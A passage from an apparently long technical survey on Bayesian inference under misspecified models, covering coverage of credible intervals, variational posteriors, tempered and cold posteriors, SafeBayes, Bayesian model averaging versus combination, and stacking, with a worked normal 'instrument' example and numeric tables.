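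For the instrument, ℓ has first derivative θ − x and second derivative 1, so A = 1 and B = 4. The posterior variance is 1/n, but the actual variance of the sample mean is 4/n. The 95% credible interval x̄ ± 1.96/√n therefore contains θ* = 0 in only about 67% of samples, whatever the number of readings. If the true variance were 1/4, the same interval would contain θ* more than 99.9% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart use this normal example to show that coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, depending on the true variance.

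A credible interval can reliably cover θ* even when θ* is not the quantity of interest. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* gives the example of an analyst who estimates the variance of normal data while wrongly assuming that the mean is 0. The estimate converges to the true variance plus the square of the true mean. If the true mean and variance are both 1, θ* is 2, with A = 1/8 and B = 3/32. The posterior variance is 8/n and the sandwich variance is 6/n, so a 95% credible interval covers 2 about 98% of the time. With a large sample, it almost never covers the true variance of 1.

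White also showed that the sandwich can be estimated without knowing P0, by averaging the second derivatives and the squared scores over the observed data. For the instrument, this estimate is the sample variance divided by n, whereas the posterior's variance does not depend on the sample variance. According to Bochkina, the sandwich is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator of θ* can have when the true distribution is unknown, so no such estimator can be as precise as the instrument's posterior implies.

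Some methods construct a posterior whose credible sets have the correct width. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data*, Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026) replace the likelihood with a function based on estimating equations and prove that the resulting credible sets have valid coverage under misspecification. A simpler option is to raise the likelihood to a power, called the learning rate, but Jewson notes that a single learning rate cannot in general match the sandwich covariance for all parameters at once.

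Correcting the posterior variance does little to improve prediction. If the analyst of the instrument widens the posterior to the correct variance 4/n, the predictive distribution after 100 readings is N(x̄, 1.04) instead of N(x̄, 1.01), but the true variance of the readings is 4. The sandwich covariance measures uncertainty about θ*, which vanishes as data accumulate.

### Variational posteriors go to the same place

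Wang and Blei (2019) prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that the mean-field variational posterior converges to θ*, the same point as the exact posterior. Their result covers models with a fixed number of parameters, under conditions close to those of Kleijn and van der Vaart. Mean-field variational inference treats the parameters as independent of one another. A distribution with all its weight on one point satisfies this, so the variational family contains the limit of the exact posterior. The member of the family closest to the exact posterior must then converge to the same point.

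The two posteriors have different widths as they converge. The variational posterior is also approximately normal, but it keeps only the diagonal entries of A. If A has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it for two parameters, the exact posterior gives each parameter a variance of about 5.3/n, while the variational posterior gives it 1/n. Wang and Blei warn that the narrower variational intervals do not necessarily cover too little, because the exact intervals may themselves be far too wide or far too narrow.

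Wang and Blei compare two errors in prediction, both measured by total variation distance, which is half the area between two densities. The variational error is the distance between the variational and exact predictive distributions. The misspecification error is the distance between the exact predictive distribution and P0. As the amount of data grows, the variational error tends to zero, because both posteriors shrink to the same point. The misspecification error tends to the distance between P_θ* and P0, which is about 0.32 for the instrument. The misspecification error therefore eventually becomes much larger than the variational error, and Wang and Blei offer this as the reason variational methods often predict about as well as slower, more exact ones.

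They also compared variational inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the exact posterior, in two simulations with deliberately wrong models. In the first, they generated counts for ten groups of individuals from a negative binomial model and fitted a Poisson model, which allows less variation. In the second, they generated documents from 15 topics and fitted a model with 10. The two methods came similarly close to the limiting posterior and predicted test data about equally well in both simulations, and in the second this held from about 200 documents onwards.

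The theory assumes that the optimiser finds the best variational posterior, not just a local optimum. For models with a hidden variable for each observation, such as a cluster label, Wang and Blei define θ* through an approximate likelihood, so the limit need not be the best member of the model family under the exact likelihood. The theory also assumes a fixed number of parameters and unlimited data, so we can conclude little from it about a network with more weights than training examples.

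Wang and Blei conclude that people who want good predictions should look for a better model instead of a more accurate approximation. That follows if the target remains the Bayesian posterior. One could also change the target, since an ensemble can have a good loss even when its members have a poor loss on average.

### The instrument in numbers

The table gives each prediction's average KL divergence from P0, in nats, over repeated samples. The plug-in prediction is N(x̄, 1) and the Bayesian one is N(x̄, 1 + 1/n). The last two columns give the same averages when the readings come from N(0, 1/4) instead.

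| Readings | Plug-in, true variance 4 | Bayesian, true variance 4 | Plug-in, true variance 1/4 | Bayesian, true variance 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.007 | 0.855 | 0.331 | 0.366 |
| 100 | 0.827 | 0.812 | 0.319 | 0.323 |
| 1,000 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.318 | 0.319 |
| unlimited | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.318 | 0.318 |

When the true variance is 4, the Bayesian prediction exceeds the limit by ½ log(1 + 1/n), or roughly 1/(2n), while the plug-in prediction exceeds it by 2/n. The Bayesian prediction is better at every sample size, by about 3/(2n), because every member of the class is too narrow and any extra width is an improvement, whatever the reason for it. In a correct model, accounting for parameter uncertainty gains only about 1/(4n²), because the harm from a wider prediction almost cancels the benefit of hedging against a misplaced centre. When the members are too wide, the same extra width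 does harm, and the plug-in prediction is better.

Both predictions are about 0.8 nats from the truth because the extra width is so small. After 100 readings, the posterior adds 0.01 to the variance of the prediction, whereas the best normal Q centred on the sample mean would add about 3.04 and reduce the average KL divergence to 0.005. The posterior gets further from this Q with every reading.

### The Bayesian reply

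A Bayesian can accept all of this and still defend the posterior. The posterior describes which member of the class is best, and after 10,000 readings there is hardly any doubt about that, since the sample mean is typically within a few hundredths of 0. Spreading the weight over centres from −2 to 2 would misreport what the analyst has learned. Jewson argues that the posterior remains valid under misspecification, provided that one agrees with the objective it minimises.

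The defence works well for estimating the instrument's centre, because the best member has θ* = 0, which is also the true mean of the readings. It works less well for an analyst who wanted the variance and got the variance plus the squared mean. It also doesn't justify the posterior's width, since a 95% interval that contains the best member only 67% of the time understates the uncertainty even about which member is best.

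For prediction, the reply amounts to a concession. The weights in Q = N(0, 3), which reproduces P0, make up for the model's fixed variance, whereas posterior weights express doubt about which single member is right, a distinction that the computer scientist Thomas Minka has pressed. A Bayesian who wanted good predictions would probably let the variance vary, and the ordinary posterior would then find N(0, 4). In an M-open problem, the analyst has no class containing P0 to switch to.

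## Tempered posteriors

An analyst who has to keep a misspecified class can still change how much the data count relative to the prior. A tempered posterior, also known as a power or fractional posterior, raises the likelihood to a power w > 0, the learning rate:

π_w(θ) = π(θ) × [ p_θ(x_1) × … × p_θ(x_n) ]^w / Z_w

Z_w again makes the density integrate to 1. With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and as w approaches 0 it returns the prior. With w = 1/2, 100 observations count as much as 50 normally would. The tempered posterior is the Q that minimises

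E_Q[ L_n(θ) ] + (1/(wn)) KL(Q ‖ Π)

so the learning rate only rescales the penalty for leaving the prior, and the first term is still the average member loss.

People choose w below 1 for different reasons. The intuitive one, which Jewson describes, is that a likelihood known to be wrong should have less influence. Jewson also reports two derivations of tempered posteriors. Miller and Dunson obtain one, approximately, by conditioning on the data falling near the observed values instead of exactly on them, and Agnoletto and colleagues obtain one by specifying only the mean and variance of the outcomes in a regression. Theorists choose w below 1 because, as Grünwald and van Ommen recount, convergence proofs need weaker conditions for any w < 1 than for w = 1, even when the model class is well specified. Others temper to get intervals with correct coverage. If a loss other than log loss replaces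 the likelihood, w also has to set the scale of the loss, because its units are arbitrary.

### A regression with easy points

The best-known argument for small learning rates comes from a regression experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen. They first simulated data that fit the model, with 50 independent N(0, 1) inputs per observation and an outcome equal to 0.1 × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) plus normal noise with variance 1/40. In the misspecified version, each observation had a 50% chance of being an "easy" point, with every input and the outcome equal to 0. The other points were generated as before but with noise variance 1/20, so the average noise variance was still 1/40.

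The analyst averages over 51 regressions, where regression p uses an intercept and the first p inputs and assumes the same noise variance σ² at every point. The prior weight of regression p is proportional to 1/((p + 2) (log(p + 2))²), which falls slowly with p. Given σ², the coefficients have independent N(0, σ²) priors, and σ² has an inverse gamma prior with shape 1 and scale 1/40, chosen to match the true average noise variance. (The journal version prints 40, apparently a misprint.)

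This model class is wrong only about the noise. It contains the true regression line, and its best single member combines that line with σ² = 1/40. That member has the smallest mean squared error in the class, and its σ² equals that error. So the posterior has a good distribution to concentrate on, and the prior puts plenty of weight near it.

Over 30 runs, the posterior's squared error was nevertheless roughly three times that of the best member up to about 100 observations. The posterior put most of its weight on regressions with far too many inputs, and its predictions implied smaller errors than it made. It recovered with more data, but this took much longer with 100 available inputs than with 50. On the data without easy points, it did very well with either number of inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many inputs the posterior would never recover, but they have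 not proved it.

Grünwald and Langford had proved such a result for classification in 2007, in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*. Their class has infinitely many members, with so many bad ones that some always happen to fit the data well. The posterior keeps most of its weight on bad members forever, though which ones keeps changing.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen", and an analyst who plotted the data would notice the pile of points at zero. But the overfitting survives many changes to the design. It persists on a smaller scale when the easy points scatter a little, and one standard prior prevents it when half the points are easy but not when the share is somewhat larger. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite a preliminary study by De Heide, who found the same overfitting in temperatures at Seattle airport and in London air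 pollution data.

### Hypercompression

The experiment looks paradoxical because the posterior predictive distribution cannot do badly in log loss over a whole sequence of observations. By the chain rule, the evidence Z is the product of the densities that the predictive distribution assigns to each successive observation, so −log Z is its total log loss. Barron's bound, which also holds for misspecified model classes, limits how far the expected total can exceed that of the best member of the class. In this regression the best member has six parameters, so the limit is about 3 log n plus a constant, and the first term is about 14 nats at n = 100. For any single member, a log loss close to the best implies a squared error close to the best.

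However, this implication fails for averages of members, such as the posterior predictive distribution. Regressions with many inputs fit the ordinary points too closely, so they underestimate σ². This helps at the easy points, where all inputs are zero, because wrong coefficients do no harm there and a narrow prediction centred near 0 scores extremely well. Dividing the variance of the prediction by four reduces the log loss by 0.69 nats at every such point. At an ordinary point, the averaged prediction has the wrong centre, but it is wider because the members' coefficients differ, and this limits the loss. The gains at the easy points outweigh the losses elsewhere. The average has noise that varies with the input, as the data do, and no member of the class can reproduce this.

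Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. Log loss is the length of an optimal code for the data, and the averaged prediction compresses the data better than the best member does. In the run they plot, its code was more than 30 nats shorter after about 90 observations. If the data came from a member drawn from the prior, a difference this large would have probability below e^−30. This follows because, for data from P_θ, the ratio of the predictive density to p_θ has expected value at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds e^K with probability at most e^−K.

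Whether this counts as a failure depends on how predictions are scored. Van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, concludes that anyone interested only in log loss should use ordinary Bayesian averaging here.

### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

SafeBayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, chooses w by predicting the observations one at a time. In the regression experiment, the candidates are 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8). For each candidate, SafeBayes computes the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 observations and records the average member loss on observation i. It then picks the w with the smallest total loss over all i.

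Grünwald and van Ommen show that minimizing the summed ensemble loss, rather than the summed average member loss, gives a w close to 1, because the ensemble loss is low exactly where hypercompression occurs. Cross-validation with log loss also failed. The average member loss cannot benefit from hypercompression, since its expected value is never below that of the best member. The two criteria differ by the Jensen gap, which they call the mixability gap.

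On most runs SafeBayes chose a w of about 0.4. With 2n observations, half of them easy points, its squared error roughly matched its error with n observations on data without easy points. This is about the best one can hope for, since the easy points carry almost no information. On the data without easy points, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. In a variant with a fixed set of 50 inputs, it did better than ordinary Bayes even though the model class was well specified, because the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior suggested.

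A small enough w works because it satisfies a density-ratio condition, which requires the density of P0 times (p_θ/p_θ*)^w to integrate to at most 1 for every θ. These products then behave like a new model class that contains P0, at θ = θ*. The tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior for this class, so the theory for well-specified classes applies and the posterior concentrates on θ*, though it takes about 1/w times as long. For the instrument, the integral is exp(θ² w(4w − 1)/2), so the condition holds for w up to 1/4.

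SafeBayes therefore helps an analyst who wants the best single member, but not one who wants an average that beats every member, because it penalises the disagreement between members that such an average needs.

### Tempering the instrument

With a flat prior, the instrument's tempered posterior is N(x̄, 1/(wn)), and its predictive distribution is N(x̄, 1 + 1/(wn)). With w = 1/10, the tempered posterior after 1,000 readings is as wide as the ordinary posterior after 100. A fixed w changes only how fast the posterior collapses, because 1/(wn) still goes to zero as n grows.

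To get the true variance of 4, the analyst needs 1/(wn) = 3, so w = 1/(3n). The learning rate must fall as data arrive, so that all the readings together always count as a third of one reading. The table gives the average KL divergence from P0 in nats.

| Learning rate | 100 readings | 1,000 readings | 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| w = 1/4 | 0.769 | 0.803 | 0.806 |
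| w = 1/300 | 0.005 | 0.478 | 0.764 |
| w = 1/(3n) | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

The third row keeps the value fixed at the ideal for 100 readings. The last row has three weaknesses, although it looks like a solution.

The factor 3 comes from the true variance, which the analyst has to estimate from the spread of the readings. The learning rate then serves as the variance parameter that the model lacks.

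Second, if the total weight of the data stays constant, a bad prior never loses its influence. With the prior N(10, 1), the posterior has a variance of 3/4 and a mean of 7.5 + x̄/4. The readings are centred at 0, but the predictions stay centred near 7.5 however many readings arrive.

The third weakness is that w changes only the width. Suppose half the readings come from N(−2, 1) and half from N(2, 1). A Q with half its weight on −2 and half on 2 reproduces this distribution exactly, with an expected log loss of 2.052. The likelihood has a single peak at x̄, and raising it to a power does not add another. With a flat or normal prior, every tempered posterior therefore gives a normal prediction. The best of these, N(0, 5), has an expected log loss of 2.224, far better than the 3.419 of the best member. But it peaks at 0, where the true distribution has a dip, and its density near there is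 more than three times the true density.

For the instrument whose true variance is 1/4, tempering with w < 1 makes predictions worse, because every member is already too wide.

### Power posteriors and prediction in large samples

The collapse at any fixed w occurs under general conditions. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that, as n grows, the predictive distributions for all learning rates between two fixed positive bounds become indistinguishable from the plug-in prediction, uniformly over the range. The proof requires the posterior to concentrate and the densities to vary smoothly near θ*, but it does not require a well-specified class. The result extends to learning rates that shrink with n, provided that wn goes to infinity, so it does not cover w = 1/(3n). It also does not cover the method of Miller and Dunson, which deliberately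 prevents concentration.

In their simplest simulation, McLatchie and colleagues drew data from N(0, 1), fitted N(θ, 1) and varied w from 0.01 to 100 over 1,000 simulated datasets. The distance between the prediction and the truth barely changed with w except at the smallest values. They then chose w by leave-one-out cross-validation, scoring the averaged prediction by log loss. With few observations, this mostly selected either w = 0, which predicts from the prior, or w = ∞, which gives the plug-in prediction. The optimisation is ill-defined because so many values of w predict equally well.

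The rate can matter a good deal when samples are small. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and is flipped three times. There is a 6% chance of three tails, after which the plug-in prediction gives heads zero probability and incurs an infinite log loss at the next head. Any finite w avoids this if the prior is spread over all the biases. Even with 100 flips, McLatchie and colleagues found some simulated datasets for which particular values of w predicted best.

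These results are consistent with those of Grünwald and van Ommen, whose regression went wrong at sample sizes where the posterior had not yet concentrated. Tempering can improve predictions before the posterior concentrates, but afterwards it cannot move them away from the best member. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) note in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* that the same holds for posteriors that replace log loss with other scoring rules.

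### Estimates and coverage

Tempering is more useful for uncertainty about parameters. Setting w = 1/4 widens the instrument's posterior so that its variance matches the actual variance of the sample mean, which raises the coverage of its 95% interval from about 67% to 95% at every sample size. For a single parameter with a large sample, the right value is w = A/B, where A is the curvature and B is the score variance. This value can exceed 1, as in the earlier example of estimating a variance while wrongly assuming a mean of 0. There A/B is 4/3, so the posterior needs to be narrower.

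With several parameters, one learning rate w may not be enough. Suppose an analyst fits N(m, v), with both m and v free, to data from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. The ordinary posterior has the right width for the mean, so w should be 1 for the mean, but it should be 0.4 for the variance. With w = 1, the 95% interval for the variance contains the true variance in about 78% of large samples. With w = 0.4, the 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean in 99.8% of them. The analyst has to choose which parameter matters more, or adjust the shape of the posterior as well as its width.

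Jewson lists several procedures for setting w. Syring and Martin directly target coverage under repeated sampling, Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior to a Bayesian version of the bootstrap, and Holmes and Walker match the information expected from an experiment. These procedures need not agree with SafeBayes, which has a different goal.

Tempering can also stabilise estimates when there are many parameters. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression with a fixed set of inputs, the mean of the tempered posterior equals the ridge regression estimate with penalty 1/w, so a smaller learning rate w shrinks the coefficients more strongly towards zero. But tempering does not make estimates resistant to outliers. With a flat prior, the instrument's posterior is centred on x̄ for every w, so mistyping one of 25 readings as 40 instead of 4.0 moves the centre by 1.44.

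Correct coverage for θ* does not make the predictions correct, so Wu and Martin proposed tempering twice, by also raising each member's density to the power w before averaging. For the instrument with w = 1/4, the tempered members are N(θ, 4) after rescaling to integrate to 1, and the prediction is N(x̄, 4 + 4/n), which converges to P0. The second tempering corrects the predictions because it changes the model class.

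### Cold posteriors in neural networks

Some researchers found that Bayesian neural networks needed tempering in the opposite direction. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) sampled network weights from approximate posteriors for image and text classification. The ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single network trained in the standard way. Predictions improved markedly when they sharpened the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, with a "temperature" T below 1. This is called the cold posterior effect. Because they sharpened the prior as well as the likelihood, their method with a normal prior centred at zero is equivalent to using w = 1/T and a narrower prior.

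The cold posterior effect was awkward for Bayesians because it suggests that one should count the data more than once. Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the cause was the standard normal prior on the weights, under which a typical network assigns nearly the same class probabilities to every image. Aitchison (2021) attributed the effect to the way people build benchmark datasets. If they keep an image only when several labellers agree on it, its label provides the evidence of several labels, and a likelihood that counts it once gives it too little weight.

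Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used a more accurate sampler that required far more computation, and found little evidence of the cold posterior effect. They attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. Augmentation makes it unclear how many observations an image represents. Noci and colleagues (2021) then showed that artificial curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the effect alone, and concluded that it probably has no single cause. In later work, Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa proved that the effect occurs only when the ordinary posterior underfits, fitting even the training data too loosely.

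McLatchie and colleagues equate the cold posterior effect with the flat curves in their simulations and say their theorem proves that the effect is much more universal. This seems too quick, because the theorem explains why large learning rates do no harm once the posterior has concentrated, whereas Wenzel and colleagues found that large learning rates gave a clear improvement. McLatchie and colleagues also acknowledge that Bayesian neural networks never meet the theorem's assumptions.

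## Averaging under uncertainty and combining models

Tempering changes how quickly the posterior narrows, but its weights still represent uncertainty about which member is best, and that uncertainty should shrink as data arrive. To keep the variance of the instrument's predictions at 4, an analyst needs weights that stay spread out, so those weights must represent something other than uncertainty about the best member.

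Both kinds of weight enter the same formula for P_Q, which makes them easy to confuse. They differ in what they assume about a whole dataset. Take K members with densities p_1, …, p_K and weights w_1, …, w_K. If a single unknown member produced all n observations, their joint density is

Σ_k w_k × p_k(x_1) × … × p_k(x_n)

Here w_k is the prior probability that member k produced everything. Bayes' rule drives these probabilities towards 0 or 1 as data accumulate. If every observation comes from a freshly drawn member instead, the joint density is

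[ Σ_k w_k p_k(x_1) ] × … × [ Σ_k w_k p_k(x_n) ]

Now w_k is the share of observations that come from member k. More data make the estimate of this share more precise but do not necessarily move it toward 0 or 1. For a single observation the two expressions are identical.

Bayesian model averaging usually means weighting a list of models by their posterior probabilities. Model combination means choosing the weights so that the average itself predicts well.

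### Three circles

*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) gives an example in which points in a plane are labeled "o" if they lie inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and "x" otherwise. Each of three classifiers uses a different circle, labeling points inside it "o" and points outside it "x". At most one classifier is wrong at any point. If the point lies inside exactly one circle, that circle's classifier is wrong, and if it lies inside exactly two, the third circle's classifier is wrong. An equally weighted vote is therefore always right.

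Bayesian model averaging moves away from the equal vote. The circles are not placed quite symmetrically, so one classifier fits the labels slightly better, and its posterior weight grows with more data. Once that weight passes one half, the weighted vote always matches that classifier's prediction. In Minka's simulation, test accuracy fell as the training set grew.

Minka argues that Bayesian model averaging assumes, when making predictions, that exactly one of the hypotheses generated all the data. No single circle generated the labels, so the assumption is false. Minka calls the method "soft model selection" because its weights reflect only an inability, so far, to tell the hypotheses apart.

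According to Minka, the weight would end up on one classifier even if the error rates were 20% and 19.99%. Suppose the analyst treats errors as random noise with probability 0.2. Each case that only one of two classifiers gets right then changes the odds between them by a factor of 4. If they disagree on a fifth of all cases, they will have disagreed about 200 times after 1,000 cases, and chance alone typically puts one of them ten or so cases ahead, which is enough for odds of about a million to one. Yet the classifier in front is the better one barely more than half the time, and it would take tens of millions of cases for the better one to lead reliably.

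### Lopsided weights in practice

Domingos (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, averaged sets of if-then rules learned from real data and found that often all but one had no influence on the result, even when their accuracies differed little. For foreign exchange trading rules, averaging over every possible rule usually gave the same answer as picking the best one. Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, reported that Bayesian averaging had consistently higher error rates than bagging, which trains each model on a random resample of the data and gives every model an equal vote.

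In *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, Monteith, Carroll and colleagues show that, on 100 cases, a classifier with 95 correct answers gets 17 times the weight of one with 94 under Bayesian model averaging.

Domingos called this overfitting, whereas Minka thinks the only thing wrong with the method is the belief that it combines models. Domingos had already provided evidence for Minka's view. If bagging worked by approximating Bayesian averaging, replacing its equal votes with posterior weights should help. Domingos tried this with decision trees on 26 datasets in *Why Does Bagging Work?* and got worse results on a large majority of them. He then trained a single model to imitate the bagged vote, using random inputs labelled by the vote. On average, this model kept about 60% of bagging's error reduction. It was typically two to six times as complex as the model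 learned directly from the data, so the vote corresponded to a model that the learning algorithm would not have chosen by itself.

Minka's remedy applies Bayes' rule to combinations of models. Monteith and colleagues tried it with ten decision trees, giving each tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3 and computing a posterior over the 59,049 resulting combinations instead of over the ten trees. Average accuracy across 50 datasets was 83.9%, compared with 81.6% for Bayesian model averaging of the same trees, 82.8% for bagging and 82.4% for a single tree. Boosting, which concentrates each new tree on the cases that earlier trees got wrong, reached 83.6%, which was not significantly different from 83.9%.

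These averages overstate how much accuracy is usually lost by using posterior weights. About 85% of the gap between Bayesian model averaging and bagging comes from three datasets. On one of them, "yeast", Bayesian model averaging had an accuracy of 31% and bagging 60%. The two methods had almost the same accuracy on many of the other datasets.

### Stacking

When each candidate is a whole model with its own parameters and prior, Bayesian model averaging weights model k by its prior probability times its evidence Z_k. Stacking ignores the evidence. In the version that Yao and colleagues developed for predictive distributions, the weights minimise

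−(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p_k(x_i | x_−i)

subject to w_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k w_k = 1. The term p_k(x_i | x_−i) is the predictive density that model k gives to observation i after fitting to all the other observations. The objective is the ensemble loss on held-out data. Holding data out matters because a model that is flexible enough to follow every observation would otherwise win weight for having memorised them.

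The objective is convex in the model weights, so finding the minimum is easy. Fitting every model n times takes much more computation, but Yao and colleagues avoid most of these fits. Removing x_i from a dataset divides the posterior density at θ by p_θ(x_i), up to a constant, so they reuse draws from the full posterior and weight each by 1/p_θ(x_i). A surprising observation can give a few draws enormous weights, so they smooth the largest weights by fitting a Pareto distribution to them, and refit the model when a diagnostic indicates that the smoothing is unreliable.

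Suppose the instrument's analyst has only three candidates, N(−2, 1), N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), while the readings come from P0 = N(0, 4). After 25 readings, the posterior weight of N(0, 1) exceeds 99% in about 98% of samples, and the expected log loss of the Bayesian model average settles at 2.919. The stacking weights approach 0.41 for N(0, 1) and 0.29 for each of the others, which gives an expected log loss of 2.161, compared with 2.112 for P0.

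Posterior weights are also sensitive to choices that hardly affect predictions. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter whose estimate will probably lie between −1 and 1. Widening its normal prior from scale 10 to scale 1,000 barely changes what the model predicts, but it cuts the model's posterior probability by a factor of roughly 100.

Duplicate candidates cause a similar problem. In one simulation, Yao and colleagues drew data from N(3.4, 1) and used eight candidate models, N(1, 1), N(2, 1), ..., N(8, 1). Bayesian model averaging converges to N(3, 1), at a KL divergence of 0.08 from the truth, while mixing N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) in proportions 0.6 and 0.4 reduces this to about 0.011. With 15 observations, adding copies of N(4, 1) pulled posterior weight towards 4 and made the predictions worse. Stacking was unaffected, because copies don't change which distributions a weighted average can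 represent.

### Where posterior weights win

Stacking does not always win. Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, used three regression models with no inputs in common. They contain inputs 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Clarke generated 100 observations from each of four true models, in which all coefficients are 1 and the noise variance is 1, and measured the squared distance between the estimated and the true coefficients. (Clarke stacked point predictions, as was usual then, not densities.)

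| Inputs in the true model | Posterior weights | Stacking | Most probable model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Posterior weights do better when the true model is among the candidates, while stacking does better when the truth combines parts of several candidates, even if all of them omit input 10. In the last row, only the first candidate is useful and the missing inputs behave like extra noise, so there are no useful parts to combine.

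Clarke stresses that the examples are narrow, with inputs, coefficients and noise of similar size. In some cases posterior weights did better than stacking even though the true model was missing from the list, but reducing the noise eventually reversed this, because less noise makes the candidates' errors more visible. Clarke suggests first stacking a list of very different models to find the promising region, then using posterior weights among the similar models within it.

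Stacking combines a list of models, but a scientific simulator has a continuous range of settings. If the simulator is deterministic, each setting predicts a single number, so a posterior that collapses onto one setting gives predictions with no spread. In 2025, Shen and colleagues chose a distribution over the settings by scoring the averaged prediction with the squared MMD. Log loss would not work because a single predicted number has no density. McLatchie and colleagues describe Shen and colleagues' method as a heuristic and a special case of their own PrO posterior, which extends the idea to any model class and any proper score.

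### Averages of other things

An average of parameter values is itself a parameter value, so the distribution it gives is always in the model class, whereas P_Q can lie outside it. The averaged parameter may also fit badly. For example, a model with two clusters fits equally well with centres (−2, 2) or (2, −2), but averaging those settings puts both centres at 0.

One can also average the log densities, exponentiate, and rescale the result to integrate to 1. For a Q split evenly between N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), the average of (x + 2)²/2 and (x − 2)²/2 is x²/2 + 2. Rescaling removes the constant, which leaves N(0, 1), the member at the average parameter value. For normal distributions with a fixed variance, averaging log densities moves the centre but never adds width. It also gives every member a veto, since an outcome to which one member assigns zero probability gets zero overall. In P_Q,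 one member that considers the outcome possible is enough. (The average member loss, which Bayes' rule uses, is minus the average log density before rescaling.)

A Bayesian mixture model assumes that each observation may come from a different member, puts a prior on the weights and the members' parameters, and infers them all by Bayes' rule. Its posterior still narrows, but around a set of weights rather than a single member. Minka's remedy is a mixture model of this kind. Stacking instead fits the members separately and then chooses the weights.

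In a hierarchical model, each group of observations has its own parameter, drawn from a population distribution whose form the analyst chooses. If each reading of the instrument is its own group and the centres follow N(μ, τ²), the readings follow N(μ, 1 + τ²), and the estimate of τ² approaches 3. With several observations per group, the data also inform the estimate of each group's parameter, just as the coin's first head raises the probability of a second to 0.68. The population distribution can remain uncertain. For two flips per coin, a smooth beta distribution of biases with both parameters equal to 0.89 gives the same four pair probabilities as an even split between 0.2 and 0.8, so no number of pairs can distinguish the two distributions.

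Nonparametric maximum likelihood uses neither a chosen form for Q nor a prior. It searches all distributions Q for the one that maximises Σ_i log p_Q(x_i). The solutions tend to be spikes. For two readings at −3 and 3, Q puts half its weight almost exactly on each reading and none in between. McLatchie and colleagues argue that these solutions, which need not be unique, are ill-suited to expressing uncertainty about θ. They also see the method as having a different goal from a PrO posterior, because it treats the averages P_Q as the model and Q as a parameter to estimate, whereas a PrO posterior measures uncertainty about θ relative to a prior. Dunker and colleagues (2025) and Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues (2026) have studied regularised versions, but McLatchie and colleagues note that these penalties do not depend on prior beliefs about θ. When the candidates have no parameters left to fit,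 as in the three-candidate example, stacking is nonparametric maximum likelihood restricted to the listed values of θ.

### Why not write down the richer model?

If the weights belong to a richer model, an analyst could write that model down and apply Bayes' rule to it. In the instrument example, adding the variance as a parameter makes averaging unnecessary. Yao and colleagues largely accept this. They prefer to fit a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, and they recommend stacking when such a model is hard to build.

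Fitting candidate models separately and then combining them can give a much worse fit than fitting them jointly. Suppose half the readings come from N(−2, 1) and half from N(2, 1), and the analyst stacks two copies of the model N(θ, 1). Fitted separately, both copies converge to θ = 0, so no choice of weights helps. Fitting the same two components jointly as a mixture model puts their means at −2 and 2 and recovers the true distribution.

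One reply is that fitting the models separately takes less computation. Yao and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on three inputs, then compared stacking three regressions, each using one input, with fitting a mixture of the three. Stacking predicted better at every correlation between the inputs that they tried, and the mixture took about 30 times as long to run. But the samples had between 4 and 50 observations. With unlimited data the mixture should do at least as well, because the stacked combination is one of the distributions it contains. The advantage of separate fits is therefore mostly limited to small samples. In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, a 2013 post on Andrew Gelman's blog, a reader similarly guesses that combined small models may beat a big one when data are insufficient.

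A mixture of similar candidates also needs a strong prior, because otherwise the data are not enough to distinguish its components. Stacking avoids this problem, but Yao and colleagues found its held-out scores poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. They suggest putting priors on the weights when there are many candidates.

The analyst also has to know how to enrich the model. In the simulation with three inputs, the true mean is the sum of three effects. A mixture uses one effect at a time, so neither stacking nor the mixture model can reproduce the truth. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yoo, 2018) also raises this limitation. With point predictions, one could give every effect a weight of 1 and add them up, but when combining densities, the weights must sum to 1 for the result to integrate to 1.

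The remaining reply is that keeping the original class preserves the scientific meaning of θ. McLatchie and colleagues interpret the weight on θ as proportional to the fraction of the data that θ describes best. For the instrument, this interpretation wrongly implies that under Q = N(0, 3) the centre wanders from reading to reading, when the centre is fixed and the noise is larger than the model assumes. Single readings fit both accounts equally well, but pairs of readings taken in quick succession could distinguish them, because a slowly wandering centre would make the two readings in a pair similar.

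## When an average of models predicts better than the best single one

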